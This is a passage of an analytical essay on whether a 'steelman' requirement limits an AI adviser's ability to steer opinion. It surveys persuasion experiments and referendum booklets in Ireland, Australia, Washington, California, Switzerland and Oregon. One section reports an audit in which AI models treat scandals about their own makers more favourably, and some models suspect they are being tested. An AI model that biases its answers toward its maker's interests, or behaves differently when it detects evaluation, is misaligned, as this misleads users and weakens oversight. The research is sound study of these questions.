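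Chong and Druckman decided in advance which arguments were strong by asking other people how effective they found them. This avoids the circularity of calling an argument strong because it won the experiment. But it still measures strength by what people find persuasive, so it can't show that the winning arguments were better supported.

Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. When a strong argument met a weak one, opinion moved towards the side with the strong argument, and the weak argument sometimes backfired. The quality of the arguments mattered more than how often people heard them. These results are probably the best evidence that presenting both sides in the same form doesn't guarantee a balanced effect. An adviser could give each side one argument of equal length and still push readers towards one side by choosing a weak argument for the other.

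However, the experiment supports screening out weak arguments as much as it supports the relocation argument. If two strong arguments tend to offset each other, an adviser who must use a strong one on each side has much less room to steer opinion. How much room remains depends on whether some strong arguments offset the other side better than others.

### When a weak argument backfires

In the earlier calculation about the label "strongest", a weak objection raised the reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 78%. Psychologists have observed a similar effect in experiments. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman of Brown University found that people given weak evidence for a prediction sometimes thought it less likely than people given no evidence did (Brown University, 2011).

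Scharfenberg (2011), in *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*, describes an experiment that researchers ran with 98 people about a month before the 2010 midterm elections. Everyone read that elections for the House of Representatives were coming up, and some also read that the *Denver Post* had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race in Colorado. The endorsement was weak evidence in the Republicans' favour. But according to the researchers' abstract, which *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reproduces, people who read such weak evidence were less willing to bet on the outcome it favoured.

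Fernbach and colleagues think this happens because people concentrate on the weak reason they are given and forget the others. Someone who hears nothing about Colorado may think about the state of the economy or the president's popularity, which are much better reasons to expect a Republican win.

In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) offer a different explanation, which is that people draw conclusions from what a speaker left out. They gave 95 students a fictional university application from James, who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, then read a reference and gave a second rating. In one version of the reference, his maths teacher wrote only that James was punctual and did his best to look smart. In another, the same sentence came from a tutor who met him once a term. In a third, the maths teacher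 praised his mathematical ability at length before adding the sentence about punctuality.

James's rating fell by less than eight points when the teacher wrote only about his punctuality. The same sentence had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor, and it raised the rating slightly when it followed praise from the teacher. The students seem to have reasoned that a teacher who knew James was good at maths would have said so, whereas the tutor might not know. One student explained that the teacher "left out lots of information about his ability."

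Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely each referee would be to mention James's ability if he had it and if he didn't. Among those who had read only the weak reference, all but four gave answers implying that the omission was evidence against him. None of those four lowered their rating of James because of the omission.

The students who read only the teacher's weak reference started with an average rating of 58. Those who read the strong one gave James about 78 before they reached the sentence about punctuality. The same teacher, supporting the same application, could therefore leave readers at about 78 or in the fifties, depending on what he included. That gap of roughly 19 to 27 points is much larger than you would expect from the averages in the table, and about half the 51 points in the invented example. But the students had never heard of James, and people who already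 have an opinion about abortion or taxes would presumably change their views less.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, give the same explanation, that listeners draw an inference from the absence of critical evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, develop a related explanation, that listeners consider why a speaker chose this piece of evidence. On their account, weak evidence should backfire only if the listener thinks the speaker is trying to persuade and would offer the strongest evidence available.

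If they are right, the steelman requirement could itself create the problem, as in the earlier calculation, because readers who know about the requirement expect the strongest objection. In Fernbach and colleagues' explanation, a weak reason would crowd out better ones whatever people expected of the speaker, so it doesn't have this implication. They report an experiment that they think rules out, at least in their own examples, that people were drawing an inference from missing evidence. Both explanations could be right in different settings, but the one about expectations seems more relevant to an adviser who announces that it follows a rule.

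Judging by the third version of the reference, a weak objection seems to do no harm if it follows a strong one. However, Harris and colleagues note that other experiments often find that people average the evidence, so a weak item dilutes a strong one. Requiring an adviser to give several objections would therefore protect readers only if at least one was strong, and perhaps not completely even then.

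### Opposing cases with and without a rebuttal

The average of zero for covering both sides combines two opposite effects. In a 1999 review, O'Keefe separated messages that rebut the opposing arguments from messages that only mention them. He summarises the results in his 2002 paper. In 42 studies, messages with a rebuttal were more persuasive than messages that ignored the other side, with an average *r* of 0.08. In 65 studies, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average *r* of −0.05. Mike Allen's 1991 review had ranked the three kinds of message in the same order.

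If the rule lets an adviser rebut the opposing case, including that case will therefore, on average, make the adviser more persuasive. In O'Keefe's review, a rebuttal also made the speaker seem more credible, at least outside advertising. Readers may see raising and answering an objection as a sign of fairness, even though the speaker chose the objection.

A ban on rebuttals would change the average effect from 0.08 to −0.05, or about four points on the IQ-style scale. That is a small change, but larger than most choices of wording make, and anyone can easily check it.

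The comparison with argument strength is less favorable to the requirement. Mentioning the other side without rebutting it reduced persuasion by 0.05, while using strong arguments instead of weak ones increased it by 0.19. If both figures applied to an adviser, its choice of arguments would matter nearly four times as much as having to include an opposing case, and the strong form of the relocation argument would seem about right.

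There are two good reasons to doubt that the figures apply so neatly. First, the two-sided messages included opposing arguments to support their own side, so those arguments were presumably not very strong. Presenting the strongest counterargument might reduce an adviser's persuasiveness by far more than 0.05. Second, 0.19 is the difference between strong and weak arguments, whereas an adviser who has to pass a screen chooses among strong ones. The figures do suggest that requiring an adviser to mention the other side achieves little unless something also ensures that the opposing arguments are good.

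### First and last place

In 1925, the psychologist Frederick Lund measured people's opinions before, between and after sets of arguments for and against three issues. The set they read first had the largest effect, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". In 1950, Harvey Cromwell found that the later arguments had more effect.

In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell found a way to reconcile such results, in an experiment described in LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporiser so that one block held everything for the plaintiff and another everything for the defendant. Then they varied when people heard the two blocks and gave their verdicts.

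| | Verdict straight away | Verdict a week later |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides heard together** | No order effect | First side does better |
| **A week between the sides** | Last side does better | No order effect |

Forgetting explains the pattern fairly well. Someone who hears one side today and the other a week later remembers the second side better if they decide right away. If they decide a week after that, the memory of both has faded.

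The top-left cell, where order made no difference, applies to someone who reads an AI's answer and decides immediately. If someone reads both sides in one sitting and votes the following week, the top-right cell applies, and the side that came first has an advantage. The adviser chooses the order but seldom knows when the reader will decide, so order is an unreliable way to influence the decision. An electoral commission is an exception because it knows the date of the vote.

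Later tests haven't produced a simple rule either. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* tested a preregistered prediction that people would give too much weight to the first of two conflicting studies. Undergraduates and academics both gave more weight to the second, because a failed attempt to repeat a finding damaged trust in it more than a failure in the original study did. So the effect of order can depend on what comes last, and a final paragraph that reads as a refutation may count for more than the same facts placed earlier. This fits the advantage that Carro and colleagues' AI debaters gained from speaking last, when nobody could answer them.

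### Opinions after talking to an AI

Most of this research used fixed texts written by people, whereas a chatbot can answer the reader's doubts. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than humans, including experts with a financial incentive. The older averages may therefore understate how persuasive an AI adviser could be.

In an early study from 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The models' responses tended to favour Joe Biden, though the researchers had not instructed them to persuade anyone. Biden's lead over Donald Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

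That is a fairly large change for a short conversation, and it was in the direction the models leaned. But people who have just discussed a candidate with a chatbot may not vote the way they say they will. The models also differed from a balanced adviser in many other ways, including tone, the facts they mentioned and how favourably they described each candidate, so we can't tell from this result how much the choice of arguments contributed.

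In a 2025 experiment, Jillian Fisher and colleagues gave models a liberal or a conservative slant and compared them with a neutral version. People who used a slanted model were more likely to adopt its positions, even when they belonged to the opposite party. The neutral comparison makes this better evidence that the slant caused the change. However, the experiment tested slant in general, and a model under a steelman requirement would have less freedom than these did.

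The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* steered people by emphasis, which is closer to an adviser's situation. But small effects add up across readers only if the emphasis keeps favouring the same side. An adviser with no instructions to steer might choose its emphasis almost at random, and its effects on different readers would then partly cancel.

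### How models describe their own makers

Finke and Casper looked for consistent bias in how AI models discuss scandals about the companies that made them, a subject in which those companies have an obvious interest. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies and gave them to 21 of the companies' models, using 25 prompts. Some prompts asked whether the story was correct, and others asked for context or what the story implied about the company. They registered their hypotheses and method before running the main experiment.

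Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourably a company's models treated stories about that company. They allowed for differences between models, stories, prompts and judges, so a company wouldn't look biased merely because its scandals were mild or its models were generous to everyone. A bias estimate of 1 would mean a model always defended its own maker completely and always condemned the others.

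Models from xAI scored 0.148, those from DeepSeek 0.082, those from Anthropic 0.047 and those from OpenAI 0.036. The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero and not statistically significant. On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's score equals about 0.6 points and OpenAI's about 0.14. Finke and Casper think even the smaller effects are substantial in practice, because a usable model could never come near a score of 1.

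One of the more extreme answers shows how a choice of argument can do this. A user shared an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. DeepSeek's model said no. It pointed out that the claim came from a competitor and that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits for using copyrighted work without permission. Both points are relevant, and a reader who saw only this answer would have no particular reason to suspect bias. (The prompt had told the model to commit to a single response, and the researchers picked the example because it was unusually favourable.)

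Finke and Casper couldn't determine why the models do this. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or caused the bias by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the tendency by itself. In its published guidance, Anthropic tells Claude to be even-handed on political topics but also to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation, and these instructions could easily conflict when the topic is Anthropic.

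For each of the four companies whose models showed a significant bias, the newest model tested was the least biased. Companies may be getting better at reducing bias, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models suggested that the user might be testing them, generally because the story was too recent for them to know about.

The audit is good evidence that an adviser's interests can bias its answers in a way that shows up only across thousands of comparisons. But it measured what the models wrote, not whether readers thought better of the companies afterwards. The models also weren't required to give the strongest opposing argument. Requiring DeepSeek's model to give the best case for regulating DeepSeek might have removed much of the bias, or the model might have chosen a case that was easy to dismiss.

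### Isolating the choice of counterargument

None of these experiments compares good counterarguments in otherwise identical balanced answers. Chong and Druckman came closest, because some of their groups read the same argument for the proposal and differed only in whether the argument against it was strong or weak. But they deliberately chose weak arguments for the weak version, and their readers had no reason to think anyone had promised them the strongest argument.

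A better test would use a claim such as "future people's welfare counts as much as ours". Every reader would get the same paragraph in favour of it. Some groups would then get one of the four objections, at the same length and with no rebuttal. Other groups would get a weak but fluent objection, and one would get none. The researchers would ask for opinions beforehand, immediately afterwards and a week later. The gap between the most and least persuasive of the four good objections would show how much influence the adviser keeps after weak objections are screened out.

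The experiment would also have to vary what readers know about the rule. Without the rule, an adviser can already present any of the objections, or none. The rule only removes options, so it could increase the adviser's influence only by changing how readers interpret what they read, as the label "strongest" did in the earlier calculation. Half the groups that read an objection should therefore hear that the adviser had to present the strongest one, and the other half should hear nothing about the rule.

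That makes 11 groups, five that know about the rule and six that don't. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that researchers need 780 people, 390 in each of two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between them. The median study in their collection had only 161 people in total. Because the effects vary so much between topics, the researchers should also test perhaps ten questions. If each person answered four of them, the experiment would need about 10,700 people, more than the 7,434 who took part in the survey by Stray, Yang and colleagues.

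One of the four objections would look the most persuasive partly by luck, so the measured gap between the best and the worst would be too large. The researchers could avoid this by using half the participants to identify the most and least persuasive objections and the other half to measure the gap between them.

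## What referendum information shows about who should write each side's case

Governments that hold referendums have had to decide who writes each side's case, usually for a booklet sent to every voter. Six places have divided the work in different ways.

| Place | Who chooses the arguments | Who can change the text | Who checks the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1998–2001 | Five officials, after inviting submissions from the public | The same officials | The same officials, informally |
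| Australia | Members of parliament who voted for or against the proposal | Nobody | Nobody |
| Washington State | A committee for each side, whose first members officials appoint | A court, in cases such as defamation | The opposing committee, in a rebuttal |
| California | An author chosen by a legal order of priority | A court, if a voter proves the text false or misleading | Nobody, unless a voter sues |
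| Switzerland | The campaign committee for its side, the government for the other | The government, if the committee's text is defamatory, plainly untrue or too long | The government |
| Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review | About two dozen randomly chosen voters | The same voters | The same voters, by questioning campaigners and experts |

### Ireland's five officials

In 1995 the Irish government budgeted £500,000 to promote a Yes vote on legalising divorce. Patricia McKenna, a member of the European Parliament, sued, and a week before the vote the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not spend public money on one side of a referendum. According to the All-Party Oireachtas Committee on the Constitution's *Sixth Progress Report* (2001), small groups of officials published balanced sets of arguments before the next few votes. In 1998 the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, gave the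 job to a Referendum Commission made up of a senior judge, the state's auditor, the ombudsman and the clerks of both houses.

The commission had to explain each proposal and set out the arguments for and against it, fairly to all interests. This was very like a steelman requirement with five officials as the adviser, except that the law didn't require the *strongest* arguments. Anyone could send in arguments, and the officials had to consider them, but they wrote the statements themselves. A speaker told Seanad Éireann (1998), the upper house, that they could also decide how best to reach voters.

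One of the Referendum Commission's first referendums, in May 1998, was on the constitutional changes that went with the Northern Ireland peace agreement, including an end to Ireland's legal claim to the North. The commission's leaflet, *The Referendum on Northern Ireland* (1998), gave the two cases about the same space. The commission added that the order of the arguments had no significance and that it could not express a view on their merits. The official result, in the commission's *Referendum on the Nineteenth Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 1998*, was 1,442,583 votes to 85,748, so the losing side received about half the space in the leaflet and 6% of the vote.

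Critics thought this absurd. The commission replied that it couldn't know the result in advance, that it had to balance the two answers and not the groups behind them, and that treating fringe views as irrelevant was undemocratic. One of the leaflet's arguments against the changes suggests that the commission had a point. It was that everyone born in Ireland would gain a constitutional right to citizenship, which would be very hard to alter later. Although this must have looked like a side issue in a vote about peace, the government held another referendum in 2004 to take the automatic right away from some children of foreign parents, and nearly four in five voters agreed.

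### Why Ireland ended the duty

In June 2001, Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Nice, which was meant to prepare the European Union for new members. The Referendum Commission's *Referendum on the Twenty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 2001* records a turnout of 35% and a No vote of 54%. On 14 December, the government took a bill through both houses in a single day. It became the Irish Statute Book's *Referendum Act, 2001* (2001), under which the commission would still explain proposals but no longer present the arguments for and against them.

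The all-party committee, which had recommended the change a month earlier, complained of "two lists of arguments, all of them detached from the contexts" that gave them weight, so voters could not judge how much each argument mattered. In Seanad Éireann's *Referendum Bill, 2001* (2001), the minister who presented the bill objected to an "almost sterilised format" that could make unequal arguments look equal. A senator who had served on the committee suggested that if the advertisements had to continue, a writer such as Maeve Binchy should draft them. Brigid Laffan, in a paper from the Jacques Delors Institute (2018), likewise blames the commission's "highly stylised arguments" for displacing real debate about the treaty.

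Low turnout, which was part of the case against the commission, is weak evidence. The Irish Times' *Fewer than 40% under 24 voted in NI poll* gives turnouts of 62% for the divorce vote in 1995, under 30% for a vote on bail in 1996, and 56% in May 1998. Officials had published both sides' arguments before all of these votes, so something else must explain most of the variation. In 2001 the governing parties barely campaigned for the treaty, as Senator Costello complained, and Laffan notes that parties were reluctant to spend their own money on it with an election approaching. The commission protested, in The Irish Times' *Referendum body 'got too little time'*, that people blamed it for difficulties it could not control.

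Few people read the material closely. About half of those surveyed after the Northern Ireland vote said they had received the explanatory booklet, and 19% said they had read all of it. Of those who did read the commission's written material, 62% rated it highly for balance and fairness.

The complaint about weight is more serious, because it applies to any adviser who presents both sides. Ranking the arguments would have left the officials vulnerable to the relocation argument, but by refusing to rank them, they gave voters two lists and no help in weighing them. In response, the committee recommended letting known campaigners make the arguments, since people judge an argument partly by who supports it, and dividing public money equally between the two sides to pay for this. The government handed the arguments over to campaigners but shelved the funding, so the state stopped supplying the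 opposing case without paying anyone else to supply it.

Opponents of the bill suspected that this was the purpose. They pointed out that the government had just lost one referendum and was planning another, on abortion. Years later Anthony Coughlan, a critic of the change, recalled in *The Jordan petition on Ireland's referendum act* that Brian Lenihan, who chaired the all-party committee, had told him in a car park, "We will fix that Stalinist body". This is an opponent's memory of a private remark, and the committee had members from several parties, but the timing looks bad even without it. (The government lost the abortion vote anyway, very narrowly.)

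Deputies disagreed about whether officials should vouch for arguments at all. In Dáil Éireann's *Referendum Bill, 2001* (2001), the record of the lower house, Deputy Sargent argued that the commission protected voters from "bogus arguments" on both sides. Another deputy compared the commission's role to the *nihil obstat*, the notice in Catholic books certifying that they contained no error, and said that people believe arguments more readily when a public body recites them. If he was right, an official list affects readers a little like the label "strongest" does. A third deputy pointed out that even a general explanation of a proposal "cannot be free from opinion or value", so the commission would still make judgments after it stopped presenting arguments.

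According to the Referendum Commission's *Report on the Referendum on the Lisbon Treaty 2008* (2008), many people still believed, seven years and several referendums after the change, that the commission's job was to give the arguments for and against.

### Australia's members of parliament

Australia leaves the arguments entirely to politicians. Members of parliament who voted for a constitutional amendment write the Yes case, and those who voted against it write the No case. On each side, a majority of the members who wish to submit a case must authorise the text. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendum booklet* (2023) explains that the commission has no legal power to amend or fact-check the cases. The commission's head, Tom Rogers, called its role "a post-box only", as reported in the Times News Group's *AEC publishes "yes" and "no" cases for Voice to Parliament* (2023).

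This is nomination, and it solves the problem of finding adherents because a recorded vote shows which members are on each side. This method works less well when people on the same side disagree.

In 1999 the Australian government proposed replacing the Queen and the governor-general with a president appointed by two-thirds of parliament. Higley and McAllister (2002) explain in *Elite division and voter confusion* that although most voters favoured a republic, most voted to keep the monarchy because republicans disagreed about how to choose the head of state. The proposal failed in every state, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Republic referendum*.

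The No case in the Australian Electoral Commission's *Your official Referendum pamphlet* (1999) urged people to vote No whether they wanted to elect the president, wanted an appointed president with better safeguards, wanted no change, or didn't know. It quoted both Phil Cleary, a republican who called the plan "a phoney republic", and Leonie Kramer, a university chancellor who thought a No vote would preserve constitutional stability.

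This was honest, and the authors openly wrote that people would vote No for different reasons. But a No vote would keep the monarchy whatever the voter's reason. A republican who disliked the proposal needed to know whether rejecting it would bring an elected president closer or rule out a republic for decades. Cleary and Kramer would presumably have given very different answers, but the pamphlet had only one Yes case and one No case, so they couldn't argue with each other in it.

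The two cases ran on facing pages, and the Yes case ended first, so several pages of the No case sat opposite pages with little more than a notice that the Yes argument had ended. The government also paid for advertising through separate Yes and No committees. It appointed their members from delegates to a constitutional convention and gave each committee up to $7.5 million, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Public Information Campaign* (2011).

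### The Voice pamphlet

In 2023 Australians voted on whether to establish the Voice, a body of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people that would advise parliament and the government. This time one of the No camps was excluded from the No case. Senator Lidia Thorpe, an Aboriginal politician, had voted against the proposal because she thought the Voice would be a "powerless advisory body". Torre (2023) reported in *Coalition insists on controlling official 'No' referendum material, Lidia Thorpe warns* that Thorpe said the Liberal–National Coalition controlled the No case and wanted her contribution only if it matched the Coalition's priorities. The Canberra Times reported that an essay by Pauline Hanson, the leader of One Nation, was also left out.

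The No case in the Australian Electoral Commission's *Your official Yes/No referendum pamphlet* (2023) argues that the Voice would have too much reach and that "no issue is beyond its scope". This may explain why republicans got into the No case in 1999 and Thorpe didn't in 2023. A monarchist can agree with a republican that a particular president would be a puppet, but members who say the Voice would be too powerful can't easily print the complaint that it would be powerless. Majority rule among the No members therefore excluded the argument that conflicted with theirs, and a reader of the pamphlet would not have known it existed.

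Nobody fact-checked either case before it was printed. For *We gave the Voice to Parliament pamphlets to fact checkers*, SBS News asked RMIT FactLab, a university fact-checking group, to comment on claims from both. The No authors wrote that the High Court, not parliament, would ultimately determine the Voice's powers. FactLab replied that constitutional experts agreed the Voice could not veto legislation or make binding demands of the government. The Yes authors wrote that earlier policies had failed because governments hadn't listened to people on the ground. FactLab replied that no one could assess this without knowing which policies they meant.

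These replies also show the limits of checking. Parliament was going to work out most of the details after the vote, so many alarming claims were predictions that nobody could prove false. An official checker would have caught some errors, but would often have had to judge how misleading a defensible sentence was, and the Australian system keeps that sort of judgment away from officials. Checks by outsiders avoid that problem, but people who read only the booklet don't see them. InDaily's *How do the voice referendum 'yes' and 'no' cases stack up?* (2023), for example, published an assessment by three law experts in the week the booklets began to arrive.

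The No authors quoted Greg Craven, a constitutional lawyer, calling the proposal "fatally flawed". They attributed the quotation and mentioned that he supported the Voice. He was still "absolutely furious", the Goulburn Post reported, and wanted it removed. A fact-checker could not have resolved his complaint, because the authors had represented his words accurately but used them to support a conclusion he rejected. Under an approval test, he could at least have objected before 12.5 million copies went out.

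Equal length didn't prevent complaints either. Some opponents of the Voice claimed that the Yes case was twice as long, but AAP FactCheck's *Voice referendum pamphlet claim doesn't measure up to scrutiny* found that the word counts were almost identical. The Yes authors had simply used more white space.

### Appointed authors, ranked authors and Swiss committees

In Washington State, a committee writes each side's statement on a ballot measure. The secretary of state and the presiding officers of the two legislative chambers appoint the first two members of each committee, considering legislators, sponsors of the measure and groups known to support or oppose it. Those two can add up to four more. The committees then see each other's statements and write rebuttals, which may not introduce new points. But if officials appoint a weak opponent, a better one has no right to take over.

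California relies more on a fixed order of priority. When several people submit an argument for the same side, the secretary of state must prefer legislators on measures that came from the legislature, and the official sponsors on measures that came from a petition. Genuine citizens' associations come next, followed by individual voters. This limits favouritism, though officials still have to choose if two associations apply. It also ranks authors by status, so a poor argument from an association is chosen over an excellent one from an individual voter.

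The state then puts the text on public display, and any voter can ask a court to change it, but the voter needs clear and convincing proof that a passage is false or misleading. Campaigns do use this check, but the test gives a judge no reason to change an argument that is true but weak. A sponsor's opponents could go without their best argument because their own author never thought of it, and a court would not add it.

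In Switzerland, a committee that has collected enough signatures to force a national vote supplies its own arguments for the official booklet. The federal government writes the rest, including the case for its own recommendation. It can also change or reject the committee's text if it is defamatory, plainly untrue or too long, so one side has some control over what the other says. When there is no committee, as with amendments that go to a vote automatically, the government has to present the views of significant minorities itself.

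The best-known failure, however, was in the government's own part of the booklet. Before a 2016 vote on ending a tax penalty for married couples, the government told voters that the penalty affected about 80,000 two-income couples, when the correct figure was about 454,000. The proposal lost by less than two percentage points, and in 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time it had done so for a national vote. Choosing the arguments carefully would not have helped, because a reader comparing them would have had no reason to doubt the background figures.

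### Randomly chosen voters in Oregon

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review has ordinary voters, rather than officials or campaigners, write each side's case. Organisers choose about two dozen voters at random, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the electorate. Over several days, the group questions both campaigns and outside experts, then writes a page for the state's voters' pamphlet with its main factual findings and the arguments on each side. Campaigners can still place their own arguments in the same pamphlet by paying a fee or collecting signatures.

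In 2010 one panel reviewed Measure 73, a proposal to lengthen prison sentences for some repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues studied how the panel's page affected voters in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018). In an online experiment, voters who read the page knew more about the measure, weighed the competing values differently and were less inclined to support it. They also found a link between using the page and voting No in a telephone survey, though some of the survey's other results were mixed. The measure still passed with about 57% of the vote.

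Later work by Kristinn Már and Gastil found that pages like this one improved readers' factual knowledge across party lines.

The effect on votes is harder to interpret. The panel's page reported that 21 of its 24 members opposed Measure 73. Readers may have changed their minds because of the arguments, or because 21 ordinary people had reached the same answer after spending a week on the question. An experiment that removed the count from half the copies would separate these two effects. The panel also depended on its organisers, who arranged the timetable and the expert witnesses, and it could write only about arguments that its members heard from others or thought of themselves.

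### From ballots to open moral questions

Nomination did solve one problem seen in Ireland, where people who disliked an argument blamed the officials who had written it. In Australia, every page of the 2023 cases had a box headed "Who wrote this?", so readers knew that politicians were speaking for their own side and could discount what they read. This gives voters some of the information about the arguments' weight that Ireland's all-party committee thought they lacked. The majority on each side also can't complain that an official misrepresented it.

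It left the minority on each side with no such protection. Officials and legislators still decide the wording of the question, the number of sides, and whether anyone may correct a false statement. Most of these decisions are written into law before anyone knows what the next referendum will be about, so it is hard to make them favour one answer. This works only while the rules stay the same, and in Ireland a government that had just lost a referendum changed them in a day.

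A referendum ballot has a fixed text and two permitted answers, and in Australia a roll call identifies each side's adherents. A question such as whether future people's welfare counts as much as ours has none of these. If an organiser asked for a single No case, the largest group of opponents would probably write it, and might mix incompatible objections, as in 1999, or leave out those it found inconvenient, as in 2023.

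Mixing them is tolerable on a ballot because everyone who votes No wants the same result in that vote. People who reject the claim about future people and people who give it little weight don't share even that goal, so each camp needs a separate case.

Mistakes and confusion are also easier to handle in a referendum. Ireland voted on the Treaty of Nice again in 2002 and approved it, so the first result, right or wrong, didn't last long. A confused voter can also choose to keep the status quo. Campaigners against the Amsterdam Treaty in Ireland used the slogan "If you don't know, vote no!", and Australia's No cases in 1999 and 2023 included the same advice. This advice makes no sense for someone trying to decide how much future people matter, because there is no existing answer to keep.
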